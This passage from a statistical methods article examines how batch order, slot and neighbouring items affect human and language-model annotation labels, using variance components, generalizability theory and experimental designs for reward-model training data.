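| The same annotator and batch, but different items | s, h | 0.15 |

Shared context accounts for the difference between 0.50 and 0.55. To estimate that difference, the company needs some pairs of annotators who saw a response in the same arrangement and other pairs who saw it in different arrangements.

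### Which terms a design can separate

The table assumes that every annotator labels several batches.

| Design | Item | Annotator | Item by annotator | Shared context | Annotator by context | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arrangement for everybody | Mixed with shared context | Yes | Mixed with residual | Mixed with item | Yes | Mixed with item by annotator |
| A separate arrangement for each annotator | Yes | Yes | Mixed with shared context and residual | Mixed with item by annotator and residual | Yes | Mixed with item by annotator and shared context |
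| Several arrangements, each for several annotators | Yes | Yes | Mixed with residual | Yes | Yes | Mixed with item by annotator |
| The same, plus changed-context repeats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A design that also includes same-context repeats splits the residual into momentary noise and personal reactions to a context. The repeats also help separate h_jc from any mood that lasted for one batch.

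In the first row, suppose response 12 appears only in batch 3, always in the same order. Every label it gets then reflects the sum of the item effect and the context shift from that arrangement. An item effect of 0.6 with a context shift of −0.4 produces the same labels as an item effect of 0.2 with no shift. Labels from a thousand annotators would give a precise estimate of the sum but no way to separate the two effects.

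Software may still report a batch component for such data. If the company assigned responses to batches at random, this component has some meaning, because responses in one batch should then be no more alike than expected by chance. Unusually high scores throughout batch 3 would suggest that the whole batch had shifted. But a contrast effect makes labels within a batch less alike, since strong responses lower their neighbours' labels and weak ones raise them. With batches of 20 and a β of −0.2, the covariance between two labels in a batch is about −0.02 times the variance of response quality. The software would report a batch component of zero, because a variance can't be negative.

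Published studies often cannot separate interaction from residual error. When each annotator labels each item once, a study can estimate only the sum of the two, as a Council of Europe text on the method explains. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures such as sentiment and political risk. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from the transcript, 33.4% from the model, and 32.2% from the interaction between model and transcript combined with residual error. Nested designs, in which different annotators label different items, separate even fewer components. Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, show that a crossed design with three factors has seven components and a nested one only five.

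### Measured and unexplained context

Like the estimate from repeated items, the shared context component does not show the direction of the effects. To estimate direction, the analyst can add the measured parts of the context (the neighbours' mean quality, the slot, and the quality of the previous item) to the model as ordinary regression terms. u_ic then contains only the part of the shared context effect that these terms do not explain.

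Suppose the component is 0.05 before these terms are added to the model, and response quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. A coefficient of −0.2 on the mean quality of 19 random neighbours accounts for a variance of 0.2² × 1/19, or about 0.002. A drift of −0.02 points per slot over 20 slots accounts for 0.013, and a carryover coefficient of −0.1 accounts for 0.010. Ignoring a small overlap between the neighbour terms, the three terms together explain 0.025, half of the component.

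The company can use the explained half to predict the effect of shorter batches or to correct existing scores. It can only average out the unexplained half. But what counts as unexplained depends on what the analyst measured. Annotators might also react to a response's rank in the batch or to a run of rude answers, and noisy reference scores leave some of the neighbours' influence unexplained.

β can also be zero on average because contrast in some annotators cancels assimilation in others. To allow for this, the analyst can let β vary by annotator (a *random slope*), which takes this variation out of the annotator-by-context term and the residual.

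### Yes-or-no labels and five-point scales

For a yes-or-no label, the usual approach is to assume an unobserved score behind it. The annotator flags a comment if

z_ijc = μ + q_i + s_j + d_ij + u_ic + h_jc + e_ijc

is above zero. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, call such a score a latent propensity.

The labels depend only on which side of zero z falls, so doubling every term would not change them. The analyst must set the scale by fixing the variance of the residual, which represents momentary noise. By convention, this variance is 1 if the residual has a normal distribution (a *probit* model) and π²/3, or about 3.29, if it has a logistic one (a *logit* model). A context variance of 0.2 in a logit model is therefore relative to a noise variance of 3.29.

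Scores from 1 to 5 need four thresholds instead of one. The annotator gives a 3 if z lies between the second and the third. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the model can represent a team that gives 4s easily and 5s almost never. The model assumes that all annotators have the same thresholds apart from a general shift in severity. An annotator who uses mostly 1s and 5s breaks this assumption, and the model may wrongly attribute that habit to strong personal taste for some responses and distaste for others. Letting the spread of the thresholds vary by annotator avoids the problem but needs many labels per annotator.

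### Pairwise choices

For choices between two responses, the analyst can extend the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B are the difference between their strengths. With A on the left, one version is

log-odds(A) = γ_j(v_A − v_B) + p_j + λR + θE(x_A − x_B) + u.

Here v is a response's strength, γ_j is annotator j's sensitivity to differences in strength, and p_j is their preference for the left side. R is 1 if the panel preferred the left response in the previous pair and −1 if it preferred the right one, so λ measures carryover between sides. E is the share of earlier responses with factual errors, x is accuracy, and θ measures whether those errors made the annotator care more about accuracy. The last term, u, is the unexplained shift for this pair in this arrangement. If a context makes both responses look better by the same amount, its effect cancels out and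 can't be detected from these data.

A model still needs p_j when the sides are randomised. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for language models used as judges. If a judge chooses the left one of two equally good responses 90% of the time, a response that would win 73% of the time without this side preference wins 96% of the time on the left and 23% on the right, for an average of 60%. A model without p_j, fitted to that average, estimates that the judge is barely sensitive to quality. For two responses of nearly equal quality, the estimated sensitivity is the true sensitivity multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the difference between the shares of left and right choices when quality is equal. Here D is 0.8, so the multiplier is 0.36.

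In four datasets, adding the position term reduced prediction error (log loss) on new comparisons by 14% to 23%. In one of them, it also moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1, matching the order from human votes. The model by Liu and colleagues also includes terms for response length and for a judge's preference for its own model family, but none for earlier pairs. Omitting the effects of earlier pairs could cause the same kind of shrinkage, because an influence left out of a logistic model can weaken the other coefficients even when it is independent of the other predictors.

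The comparisons the company collects determine whether the data can separate all these terms, as *DIAL* (2026) points out for display order. If A is always shown to the left of B, that comparison alone can't distinguish A's strength from the annotator's side preference. The strengths' origin and unit must also be fixed, for example by making the strengths sum to zero and setting one reference annotator's sensitivity to 1.

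### Why the shares depend on the scale

The percentage of label variance that context explains depends partly on which responses are tested. Suppose the total variance is 1.00 and context contributes 0.05, or 5%. If a company tests only middling responses and the variance among responses falls from 0.50 to 0.10, the total falls to 0.60, and the same context variance is now 8% of it.

The share of variance attributed to context also depends on whether the model uses raw labels or latent scores. In a logit model, a context shift of 0.5 raises a comment's chance of being flagged from 50% to 62%, but from 95% to only 97%. If most comments are clear cases, context will explain very little of the variance in the raw labels, even if it strongly affects the borderline ones. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reports that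 for MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, variation connected with prompt wording made up 2.7% of the variance on the raw scale and 6.1% in a logit model of the same data.

The share of variance that context contributes also differs from the share of decisions it changes. If latent scores are normally distributed and the threshold is at the median, two labels whose latent scores have correlation ρ differ with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Xie and Alanwar calculate that a context contributing 1% of the latent variance changes 4.5% of decisions, and one contributing 10% changes 14.4%.

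Those figures apply to an annotator without momentary noise, such as a language model that always gives the same output for the same prompt. Human noise hides much of the effect. With the components from the example above, a label would flip in 17.7% of same-context repeats (ρ = 0.85) and 20.5% of changed-context repeats (ρ = 0.80). The 5% context component adds 2.8 percentage points, although it would flip about 10% of decisions by itself. If changing the context raises the flip rate less for people than for a language model, that therefore doesn't show that people are less sensitive to context.

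### Fitting the model

Messing estimates the components by *restricted maximum likelihood*, which finds the variances that best fit the data while allowing for the averages the model also has to estimate. In lme4, the software he uses, the company's model for numerical scores would be

`score ~ neighbour_quality + slot + previous_quality + (1|item) + (1|annotator) + (1|item:annotator) + (1|item:arrangement) + (1|annotator:arrangement)`

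where each bracket adds one random effect. The item-by-annotator bracket only works if some annotators label an item more than once.

An older method compares averages and finds each variance component by subtraction, so estimates can be negative. Bayerl and Paul reanalysed a study of phonetic transcription and got negative estimates for 5 of 15 components, which they set to zero. A negative estimate usually means the true component is small or there were too few data. It can also mean the model is wrong, as with a contrast effect in fixed batches. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) keeps negative estimates while calculating the other components and sets them to zero only for reporting, which avoids distorting the other estimates.

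An estimate of zero is weak evidence that context has no effect, so the company should report an interval. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, works badly near zero because the uncertainty is lopsided and the lower end may be negative. Simulating new datasets from the fitted model and refitting it to each one gives a better interval. If annotators were randomly assigned to arrangements, the analyst can also test for shared context by reassigning whole annotators to imaginary arrangements many times and checking how often the component comes out as large as the real one.

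Thousands of labels from a handful of annotators don't help much in estimating how severity varies between annotators. Assuming severity is normally distributed, the table shows how uncertain the estimate of its standard deviation would be even if the company knew each annotator's severity exactly.

| Annotators | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.57 to 3.7 |
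| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 |

The same holds for sessions. If all the labels come from three afternoons, the variance between sessions is almost unknown. The variance of the shared context term can be estimated more precisely because the term has a separate value for each response in each arrangement, so 100 responses in five arrangements provide 500 values.

### Generalizability theory

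The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed *generalizability theory* in the 1960s and 1970s to find out how much a test score depends on the particular tasks and raters. Brennan (1992), in the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, distinguishes a *generalizability study*, which estimates the variance components, from a *decision study*, which uses them to predict how reliable other designs would be.

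Suppose the company's pilot produced the components above, and it now wants the average score of five annotators for each response. If all five see the response in the same arrangement, the error variance is

0.05 + (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15)/5 = 0.14.

If each of them sees it in a separate random arrangement, the error variance is

(0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15)/5 = 0.10.

The *index of dependability*, the share of the variance in the averages that reflects real differences between responses, is 0.50/0.64 = 0.78 in the first case and 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 in the second. The company would need nine annotators with a shared arrangement to match the dependability of five with separate ones.

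| Annotators per response | Error variance, one shared arrangement | Two arrangements | Separate arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.073 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.005 |

Adding annotators does not remove the effect of a shared context because, as with a shared order, all their labels contain the same shift. Showing each of two arrangements to half the annotators is enough to halve the variance of this shift, which is useful when the labelling software can't shuffle batches for each person.

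These figures are for *absolute* error, which includes the annotators' severity. Absolute error is the right measure if different responses go to different annotators, or if the company compares scores with a fixed pass mark. If the same five people label everything, their severity shifts all scores equally and does not affect the ranking. The *relative* error variance, which leaves severity out, is then 0.11 with a shared arrangement and 0.07 with separate ones. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that the average of seven language models reached a reliability of 0.80 for ranking transcripts on ten of their 13 measures, but reached it for the level of the scores on only five.

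A company that has used only one arrangement will overestimate the reliability of its labels. In its data, the item component appears to be 0.55 because it includes the shared context, and the error variance with five annotators appears to be 0.09. The index of dependability is therefore 0.86 instead of 0.78. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one". His main example is an exam with a single essay question, where several raters mark each candidate's essay. High agreement between the raters does not show how candidates would have done on another question. Repeating the study with a new question each time doesn't help, because each repetition still has only one question. Brennan suggests a smaller additional study in which the same people answer at least two questions. The company could similarly have a few hundred responses labelled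 again in a second arrangement.

Small components therefore deserve attention if averaging does not reduce them. Bayerl and Paul suggest as a rule of thumb that a component below 8% might count as small. The shared context in this example accounts for 5% of the variance of a single label but 36% of the error in the average of five labels.

### Four annotators and two codings of one label

Chew and colleagues applied a model of this kind to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The model predicted whether a label differed from the consensus, so its item component measures how error-prone an item is, not what its label should be. On the logit scale, the standard deviations were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for "trials". An item one standard deviation harder than average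 therefore had about twice the odds of an error.

The trial component (0.22) reflects a difference between two definitions of an error, because the two trials are two ways of coding the same label. In the first, a label counted as an error if it differed from the consensus. The second also took into account whether the annotator, looking back two months later, thought their explanation for the label made sense. Chew and colleagues interpret the component as a sign of situational noise within annotators, but nobody labelled the item again or changed its neighbours or position. Randomising context would require showing the same items in different, randomly chosen arrangements.

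The estimates are also very uncertain. By the arithmetic in the table above, a standard deviation of 0.30 estimated from four annotators is compatible with true values from 0.17 to 1.1. If the trial effect has only two levels, as the description suggests, its 95% interval would run from 0.10 to about 7. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that sparse designs can confound the components, and they leave order effects to future work.

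Changing the definition of an error also reversed the pattern. When an error meant that annotators later rejected their own explanation, the standard deviation was 1.19 between annotators and only 0.05 between items. Variance components therefore depend on the outcome being measured as well as on the annotators.

### Three people rating emojis

*Crossed* data make the decomposition easier. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, asked three Bangla speakers to rate how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Every annotator rated every combination of sentence and model, giving 6,960 ratings. Annotators accounted for 29.1% of the variance from random factors, items for 7.3%, the interaction of item and annotator for 22.9%, and the residual for 32.6%.

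Sadab and Sakhawat originally published a ranking of the eight models. A conventional test, which treats the three annotators as the only people of interest, finds clear differences between the models (F = 18.62). If the annotators are a sample from a larger population, the test should compare the differences between models with how much the annotators disagree about them, and it then finds no clear differences (F = 0.59, p = 0.76). Removing one annotator changed the top-ranked model in two of three cases.

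According to the decision study, the current design has a reliability of 0.336, and it would take 27 annotators to reach 0.8. These figures seem too optimistic, because the models' average ratings varied less than annotator disagreement alone would produce if all eight models were equally good. The standard estimate of the real variance between models is therefore negative. Counting the entire observed spread of the eight averages as real reproduces the 0.336. The data give no basis for saying that 27 annotators would be enough, because they contain no clear evidence of a difference between the models.

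The estimate of the annotator component is just as uncertain. The three annotators' mean ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, which gives a standard deviation of 0.76 points, with an interval from 0.40 to 4.8, although the scale spans only four points. Sadab and Sakhawat also call their variance estimates imprecise.

Their model has no term for order, session or batch. If all annotators saw the sentences in the same order, shared context effects would be included in the item and model components. If each annotator saw a different order, these effects would add to the residual and the annotator interactions. Either way, the 32.6% is not an estimate of momentary noise alone.

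### Judges, prompts and missing batches

Messing's study applies the same approach to automated pipelines, with terms for the item, prompt wording, language model, *temperature* (which controls how random the output is), repeated calls and several interactions. In one application, three language models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, differences between items within a hazard category for 20.8%, the interaction between item and judge for 16.7%, and the interaction between prompt and judge for 12.4%.

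These percentages are not comparable with those from the emoji study because they are shares of the variance in the benchmark's *average* score, where noise in single labels has mostly cancelled out. Repeated calls contributed less than 0.5% of that variance, although their results varied considerably for individual items. The variance of single labels is the relevant measure for a pipeline that uses each label separately, for instance to train a reward model.

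Messing also shows that ignoring a shared source of error can make confidence intervals too narrow. In simulations with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, he used one judge and one prompt to calculate the usual 95% intervals for the average over all judges and prompts. With 2,000 comparisons per sample, the intervals contained that average only 78% of the time, and coverage was better with 100. More data made the intervals narrower, but they still centred on the average for that judge and prompt. A single shared arrangement of a batch would have the same effect.

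Messing's model has no term for the other items in a batch, their order or the item's own position, and Xie and Alanwar note that batch composition is missing from his list of sources. The omission doesn't matter if every item has its own prompt. But if a pipeline puts 25 items in each prompt and always uses the same batches, the estimated item effect will include the context effect. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, name order and position effects as a source of variance, but their experiments vary wording, framing and the choice of model. Estimating the missing component requires placing the same items in several random batches and recording which items shared each prompt.

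## Measuring context effects when a language model does the labelling

A language model can label the same response in a hundred different batches without fatigue or memory of earlier batches, so an experimenter can compare many more contexts than she could with human annotators.

Xie and Alanwar separated the effects of order, slot and membership. They sampled 2,000 items for each of three tasks: judging how harmful social media comments are, grading students' short answers to science questions, and predicting star ratings from the text of reviews. Each prompt contained 25 items, and the model returned one digit per item. Xie and Alanwar turned each digit into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a comment was harmful enough to flag. The models always wrote the most probable next token, so they had almost none of the momentary inconsistency that people show.

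### Four ways to redraw a context

Xie and Alanwar shuffled the 2,000 items and split them into 80 batches. They then changed the batches in four ways and counted how many decisions differed from the originals. The last column gives results for one small model, Qwen3-4B, on short answers.

| Condition | Order of neighbours | Slot | Membership | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the item's slot, reorder its neighbours | New | Same | Same | 9.3% |
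| Reorder the whole batch | New | New | Same | 12.0% |
| Keep the item's slot, bring in new neighbours | New | Same | New | 12.2% |
| New random batch | New | New | New | 13.5% |

For yes-or-no labels, the flip rate is twice the variance that the changed parts of the context produce, so subtracting one row from another isolates a component. Reordering the whole batch changes everything except membership. The extra flips in a new random batch must therefore come from membership, and the same reasoning works for the slot:

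- membership: 13.5 − 12.0 = 1.5 percentage points
- slot: 13.5 − 12.2 = 1.3 points
- order: 9.3 points
- interaction of slot and membership: 13.5 − 9.3 − 1.5 − 1.3 = 1.4 points

The interaction covers neighbours that matter only when the item is in certain slots. The subtraction is valid because random batching makes the three parts of the context independent of one another.

Order gets the largest share partly because all four conditions change the order, so the order component includes every effect that depends on order at all. Suppose a brilliant answer lowers another answer's grade only when it comes immediately before that answer. Most of this effect counts towards the order component, although it would also disappear if the brilliant answer moved to another batch.

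Xie and Alanwar ran the full design on five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. In the two harder tasks (harm and short answers), order accounted for 42% to 69% of the difference between two random batches on the latent scale, the slot for 9% to 32%, and membership for 1% to 25%.

Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, made a similar subtraction for a model that picks out the documents relevant to a search query. For each query, they placed one relevant document in 30 batches of ten. The variance of the model's verdict on that document was 0.062 when the batches were identical, 0.103 when the same documents appeared in new orders, and 0.113 when the other documents changed too. Verdicts varied even across identical batches because the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and that reasoning varied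 randomly.

Membership therefore added 0.010, which is 9% of the total variance but about a fifth of the variance due to context. In the main experiment by Xie and Alanwar, membership made up at most 14% on the same yes-or-no scale. The difference may arise because relevance can legitimately depend on the other documents. Huang and colleagues give the example of a passage about sea urchins destroying kelp forests. Its relevance to a question about sea otters is clearer beside a passage explaining that otters control the urchins.

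### Changes that should make no difference

A model's decisions can also change for trivial reasons, so the flip rate for new batches needs a baseline. Xie and Alanwar used three controls, all with the batches unchanged. They renamed the item keys (from "c0" to "m0", for instance), reworded the instruction, and processed the prompts one at a time instead of several in parallel. The last control measures *numerical noise*, small rounding differences that can change a close decision.

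Numerical noise alone changed 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions in the two harder tasks. The table compares new random batches with whichever control changed the most decisions.

| Task | Models | New random batch | Largest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Five with 4–9 billion parameters | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Harm | Four with 14–32 billion | 8.4–14.6% | 2.6–5.5% |
| Short answers | Five with 4–9 billion | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
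| Short answers | Four with 14–32 billion | 5.9–10.6% | 1.8–4.7% |
| Star ratings | Five with 4–9 billion | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |

New batches changed 11% to 22% of the smaller models' decisions on the harder tasks and 6% to 15% of the larger models'. The controls are essential for weak models. In an earlier study of harmful comments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, putting comments into batches changed 24.0% of decisions, but renaming the keys of single comments changed 24.2%.

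Star ratings are easier, and a new batch rarely moved a review across the cutoff between three and four stars. It did change the rating for 16% to 21% of reviews, mostly to a neighbouring rating on the same side of the cutoff. These changes would still affect a reward model trained on the full scores.

All nine models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which could be more or less sensitive to context. Smaller batches help only a little. Even with five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of the smaller models' decisions on the harder tasks differed from those they made when given each item alone.

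### A test that depended on the first slot

Before the experiment, Xie and Alanwar set a criterion for membership, meaning which neighbours an item has. The interval for membership's share had to lie above zero on at least two tasks for at least three of the five models. They calculated the share by keeping the item in the same slot and comparing results with new neighbours to results with reordered neighbours. The share was between 22% and 44%, and the results clearly met the criterion.

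This calculation underestimated the effect of order and therefore attributed too much to membership. To measure the effect of reordering alone, Xie and Alanwar held five slots fixed in each batch, including the first. The model writes the first verdict before any others exist, and reordering the neighbours changed only 4.0% of decisions there, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the other fixed slots. The first slot made up a fifth of the fixed slots but is only one of 25 slots in a normal batch, so the estimate gave it too much weight.

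With the correct weights, the membership share falls to between 10% and 30%, and only one model passes on two tasks. Adding the items that kept their slots by chance brings that count back to three. Xie and Alanwar call the corrected result borderline.

The simpler calculation subtracts the result for a reordered batch from the result for a new random batch, and doesn't use the fixed slots. In a follow-up, the models graded every batch in nine orders. The main effect of membership by this calculation was 11% to 22%, smaller than the original estimate, with intervals above zero for all five models on both harder tasks.

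### Why accuracy hardly moves

Xie and Alanwar measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. On the harder tasks, labelling items in batches instead of singly changed the smaller models' AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. With batching, the share of comments that Gemma-4 flagged fell from 49% to 31%, while its AUROC rose slightly.

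Accuracy records only the balance of improvements and mistakes. If e_A and e_B are the error rates in two contexts and e_AB is the share of items that are wrong in both, the flip rate is

F = e_A + e_B − 2e_AB.

With an error rate of 25% in both contexts and 17.5% of items wrong in both, accuracy is identical but 15% of decisions differ.

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) argue for batching in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets in batches of up to 1,000. Six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy in batches of up to 100, which cut token costs by more than 80%. They point out that this loss is smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which ranged from 6% to 21%. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because labels that batching corrects offset the errors it introduces, whereas the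 disagreement rate counts every difference. A batch that corrects 10% of yes-or-no labels and makes another 11% wrong lowers accuracy by one point but changes 21% of the labels. They also shuffled the tweets only once, so their data can't show how labels vary between batches of the same size.

In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) counted the individual decisions that changed with batching. Two models decided which of 6,642 scientific papers belonged in five literature reviews, first one paper at a time and then in batches of 20. Batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of the decisions by Llama-3.3-70B, depending on the review, and 1.3% to 14.0% of those by GPT-5-mini. In one review, Llama's F2 score, which penalises missed papers more heavily than wrongly included ones, rose from 0.37 to 0.46 even though 85 decisions became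 worse and 29 improved.

Batching made Llama include more papers in the four reviews where few papers were relevant, and far fewer in the one where about half were. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend towards a middling number of inclusions per batch, much as the LinkedIn workers seemed to expect a certain number of bad comments. But the five reviews differ in many other ways, so a better test would vary the share of relevant papers across batches from a single review. The study also used one fixed set of batches, so it can't separate the effects of order, slot and batch membership.

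Adding a sentence about the share of relevant papers to the batched prompts changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions, whereas the same sentence changed 0.9% to 2.3% of them when Llama saw one paper at a time. Hida and colleagues read this as a sign of low random noise, but the result looks odd, and it would be worth checking that the sentence reached the model.

### Why flips grow with the square root of the variance

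Suppose a model's underlying harm scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and it flags every comment above 50. If a new context raises all scores by 2 points, the comments that scored between 48 and 50 flip to flagged, which is 2% of the total. If it raises them by 4 points, 4% flip. Doubling the shift doubles the flips but quadruples the variance due to context, so the flip rate is proportional to the square root of that variance.

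For normally distributed scores, Xie and Alanwar derive the approximation

F ≈ (√(2D)/π) × e^(−h²/2),

where D is the share of the latent variance that changes with the context, and h is the distance from the average score to the threshold in standard deviations. With the threshold at the average, quadrupling the share from 1% to 4% doubles the flip rate from 4.5% to 9.0%.

AUROC, by contrast, falls roughly in proportion to the variance that context adds. Suppose two classes are equally common, the threshold is halfway between them, and context accounts for 10% of the variance within each class. If AUROC would be 0.80 without context effects, it falls to 0.79 with them, while about 12% of decisions differ between two contexts.

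### Voting over reordered batches

A common remedy is to label the same batch in several orders and take the majority decision for each item. This averages out the effects of order and slot, but each item still has the same 24 neighbours in every order.

Suppose the model flags a comment in 70% of the possible orders of batch A and 30% of the possible orders of batch B. With one random order of each batch, the two decisions differ 58% of the time. With a majority vote over very many orders, the model always flags the comment in batch A and never in batch B, so the decisions always differ. Voting removes the noise from ordering that sometimes hid the effect of batch membership.

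For most items, voting over more orders helps, but slowly. Qwen3-4B's decisions on short answers differed between two batches in 12.9% of cases when each batch was labelled in one order. This fell to 9.7% with a vote over three orders, 8.5% with five and 7.4% with nine. Across the five models and two harder tasks, 52% to 60% of the flips remained after nine orders, which took nine times as much computation.

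Membership explains only part of this. In Xie and Alanwar's fitted threshold model, 42% to 45% would remain even without a main effect of membership, because a majority vote does not reflect how far each score lies from the threshold. This also means that nine new random batches should work better than nine orders of the same batch, for the same number of labels. Camuffo and colleagues already advise researchers to label each text with several prompts, repeated runs and different models. Drawing new batches for each run would average out context effects without extra labelling.

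Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, studied a use closer to the company's. A model scores several responses in one prompt, and the best and worst become a "chosen" and "rejected" pair for training another model. With an untrained Qwen3-4B, reordering the responses changed this pair 87.7% of the time, compared with 92% if the best and worst of four responses were picked at random. Averaging the scores over ten orders reduced the rate to 63.6%. Training the model to give each response similar scores in different orders reduced it to 66.1% with only one order per prompt.

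Frohmann and colleagues confirmed that ranking quality is a poor guide to stability. Five trained models had almost the same ranking quality when scoring documents for search queries. But when the researchers shuffled the documents, the overlap between the sets of documents above a score cutoff ranged from 66% to 84%, depending on the model. Shuffling changed which documents shared a prompt as well as their order, so the instability includes the effects of both.

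### Voting over different batches

Voting over many random batches also averages out the effect of which other items are in the batch, but the winning label may differ from the one the item gets on its own. If a model grades an answer as correct when it is alone and as partially correct in 80% of batches, more votes only make "partially correct" more likely to win.

Xie and Alanwar tested for context effects by placing each item in fifteen random batches. On average, a single batch disagreed with the single-item decision in 16.0% of cases, and the majority decision across the fifteen batches disagreed in 12.6%. Some models flagged fewer items in batches. After Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold to equalise the number of positive decisions, the majority decision still disagreed in 10.4% of cases.

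The single-item label can be wrong. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority label from fifteen batches matched the human label more often than the single-item label did on the items where the two differed.

If the company wants labels that cannot depend on other responses, it can put one response in each prompt. This need not cost much more, because many providers charge less for instructions they have already processed and cached. For example, if the instructions are 1,000 tokens long and each response is 100, one response per prompt takes 1,100 input tokens per response, while a batch of 25 takes 140 per response. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, those 1,100 tokens cost as much as 200 uncached ones.

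### Editing the neighbours' texts and verdicts

Neighbours can influence a model in two ways. It reads their texts, and it also reads the verdicts it has already written for them.

To separate the effect of the neighbours' texts from that of the earlier verdicts, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote the digit for a target item. They replaced either the texts or the verdicts with those from another batch, kept everything else the same, and recorded the probability of each digit. They tested 200 targets per task, each in both the middle and the last slot. On the harder tasks, replacing only the texts changed 9% to 26% of decisions, and replacing only the verdicts changed 7% to 23%.

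Replacing both the earlier texts and their verdicts changed 9% to 22% of decisions, which was less than either edit alone in seven of ten combinations of model and task. A mismatch between texts and verdicts seems to change decisions by itself, so the single edits probably overstate each influence and can't be used to divide the effect between the two. The content of the verdicts still matters. Lowering the earlier verdicts by one level changed 8% to 54% of decisions, while replacing them with the verdicts the same texts received when labelled alone changed only 2% to 12%.

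### Earlier scores in the prompt

Some pipelines deliberately put an earlier score into the prompt, for instance when a model judges a revised text. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt contained no history. Another described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a supposed previous score, which was a random number below the pass mark of 4.

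Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.41 points. As with Eickhoff's invented vote counts, some of the drop may have come from reasonable trust in the history. The history also added several things to the prompt at once, and Kapetanovic and colleagues note that isolating the effect of the number would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in the same place.

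A follow-up with GPT-4.1 and one summary shows why an experiment needs a group without any displayed score. Adding the history lowered the summary's score by 0.43 points on average, and the score rose by 0.27 points for each additional point in the displayed score. A warning to ignore the history reduced this slope to almost exactly zero, but the average drop was still 0.46 points. An experimenter who compared only different displayed scores would have missed this drop and concluded that the warning worked.

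The warning did help in a test with real moderation decisions. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 messages correctly without a history. When the prompt showed a wrong label as the earlier decision, the model switched to that label for 17 of them (10.2%). With the warning, it switched for 7 of 163 (4.3%). Kapetanovic and colleagues did not run the unchanged prompt twice, so a few of these labels might have changed anyway.

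### What carries over to people

Random batches and the subtraction also work with human annotators, but no annotator should label the same response five times. Each annotator can label the original batches and, two weeks later, one of the four altered versions, chosen at random. The experimenter then subtracts the flip rates of the four groups as before.

Momentary inconsistency affects all four groups. It cancels in the estimates for membership and slot, which subtract one flip rate from another, but stays in the order component. It adds only a little numerical noise there when a model does the labelling, but could be most of the component when people do, so experiments with people need same-context repeats as a fifth group. People may also recognise a reordered batch from memory more easily than one with new neighbours, which would look like an effect of membership.

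The same edits don't work on human annotators, because an experimenter can change the texts they read but not the labels they remember giving. A false record of their earlier answers would conflict with their memory of the real ones.

The models also read all 25 items before writing the first digit, so later items could influence earlier verdicts. A person who sees one response at a time can be influenced only by earlier responses, so the number of responses that can affect a verdict depends on its position in the batch. Showing annotators the whole batch before they score anything would make the two experiments more comparable, but it would also change the task that the company wants to study.

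## Combining the designs in one study, with sample sizes and a worked plan

The company must now decide whether to keep showing every annotator the same batches of 20. It counts a response as acceptable if it scores 4 or 5, so it worries most about responses whose scores cross the line between 3 and 4 because of neighbouring responses. A single study can measure how often this happens, along with carryover, drift and decoy effects, if the experimenter keeps the designs from interfering with one another.

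### The smallest effect that matters

With enough labels, a study can detect an effect too small to be worth fixing, so the company should first decide how many extra flips would matter. An experiment by Wu gives a rough guide. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses after randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels of some pairs. The *reward margin* is the average gap between a model's scores for the chosen and the rejected response. It halved at 16.3% wrong labels for DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and at 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

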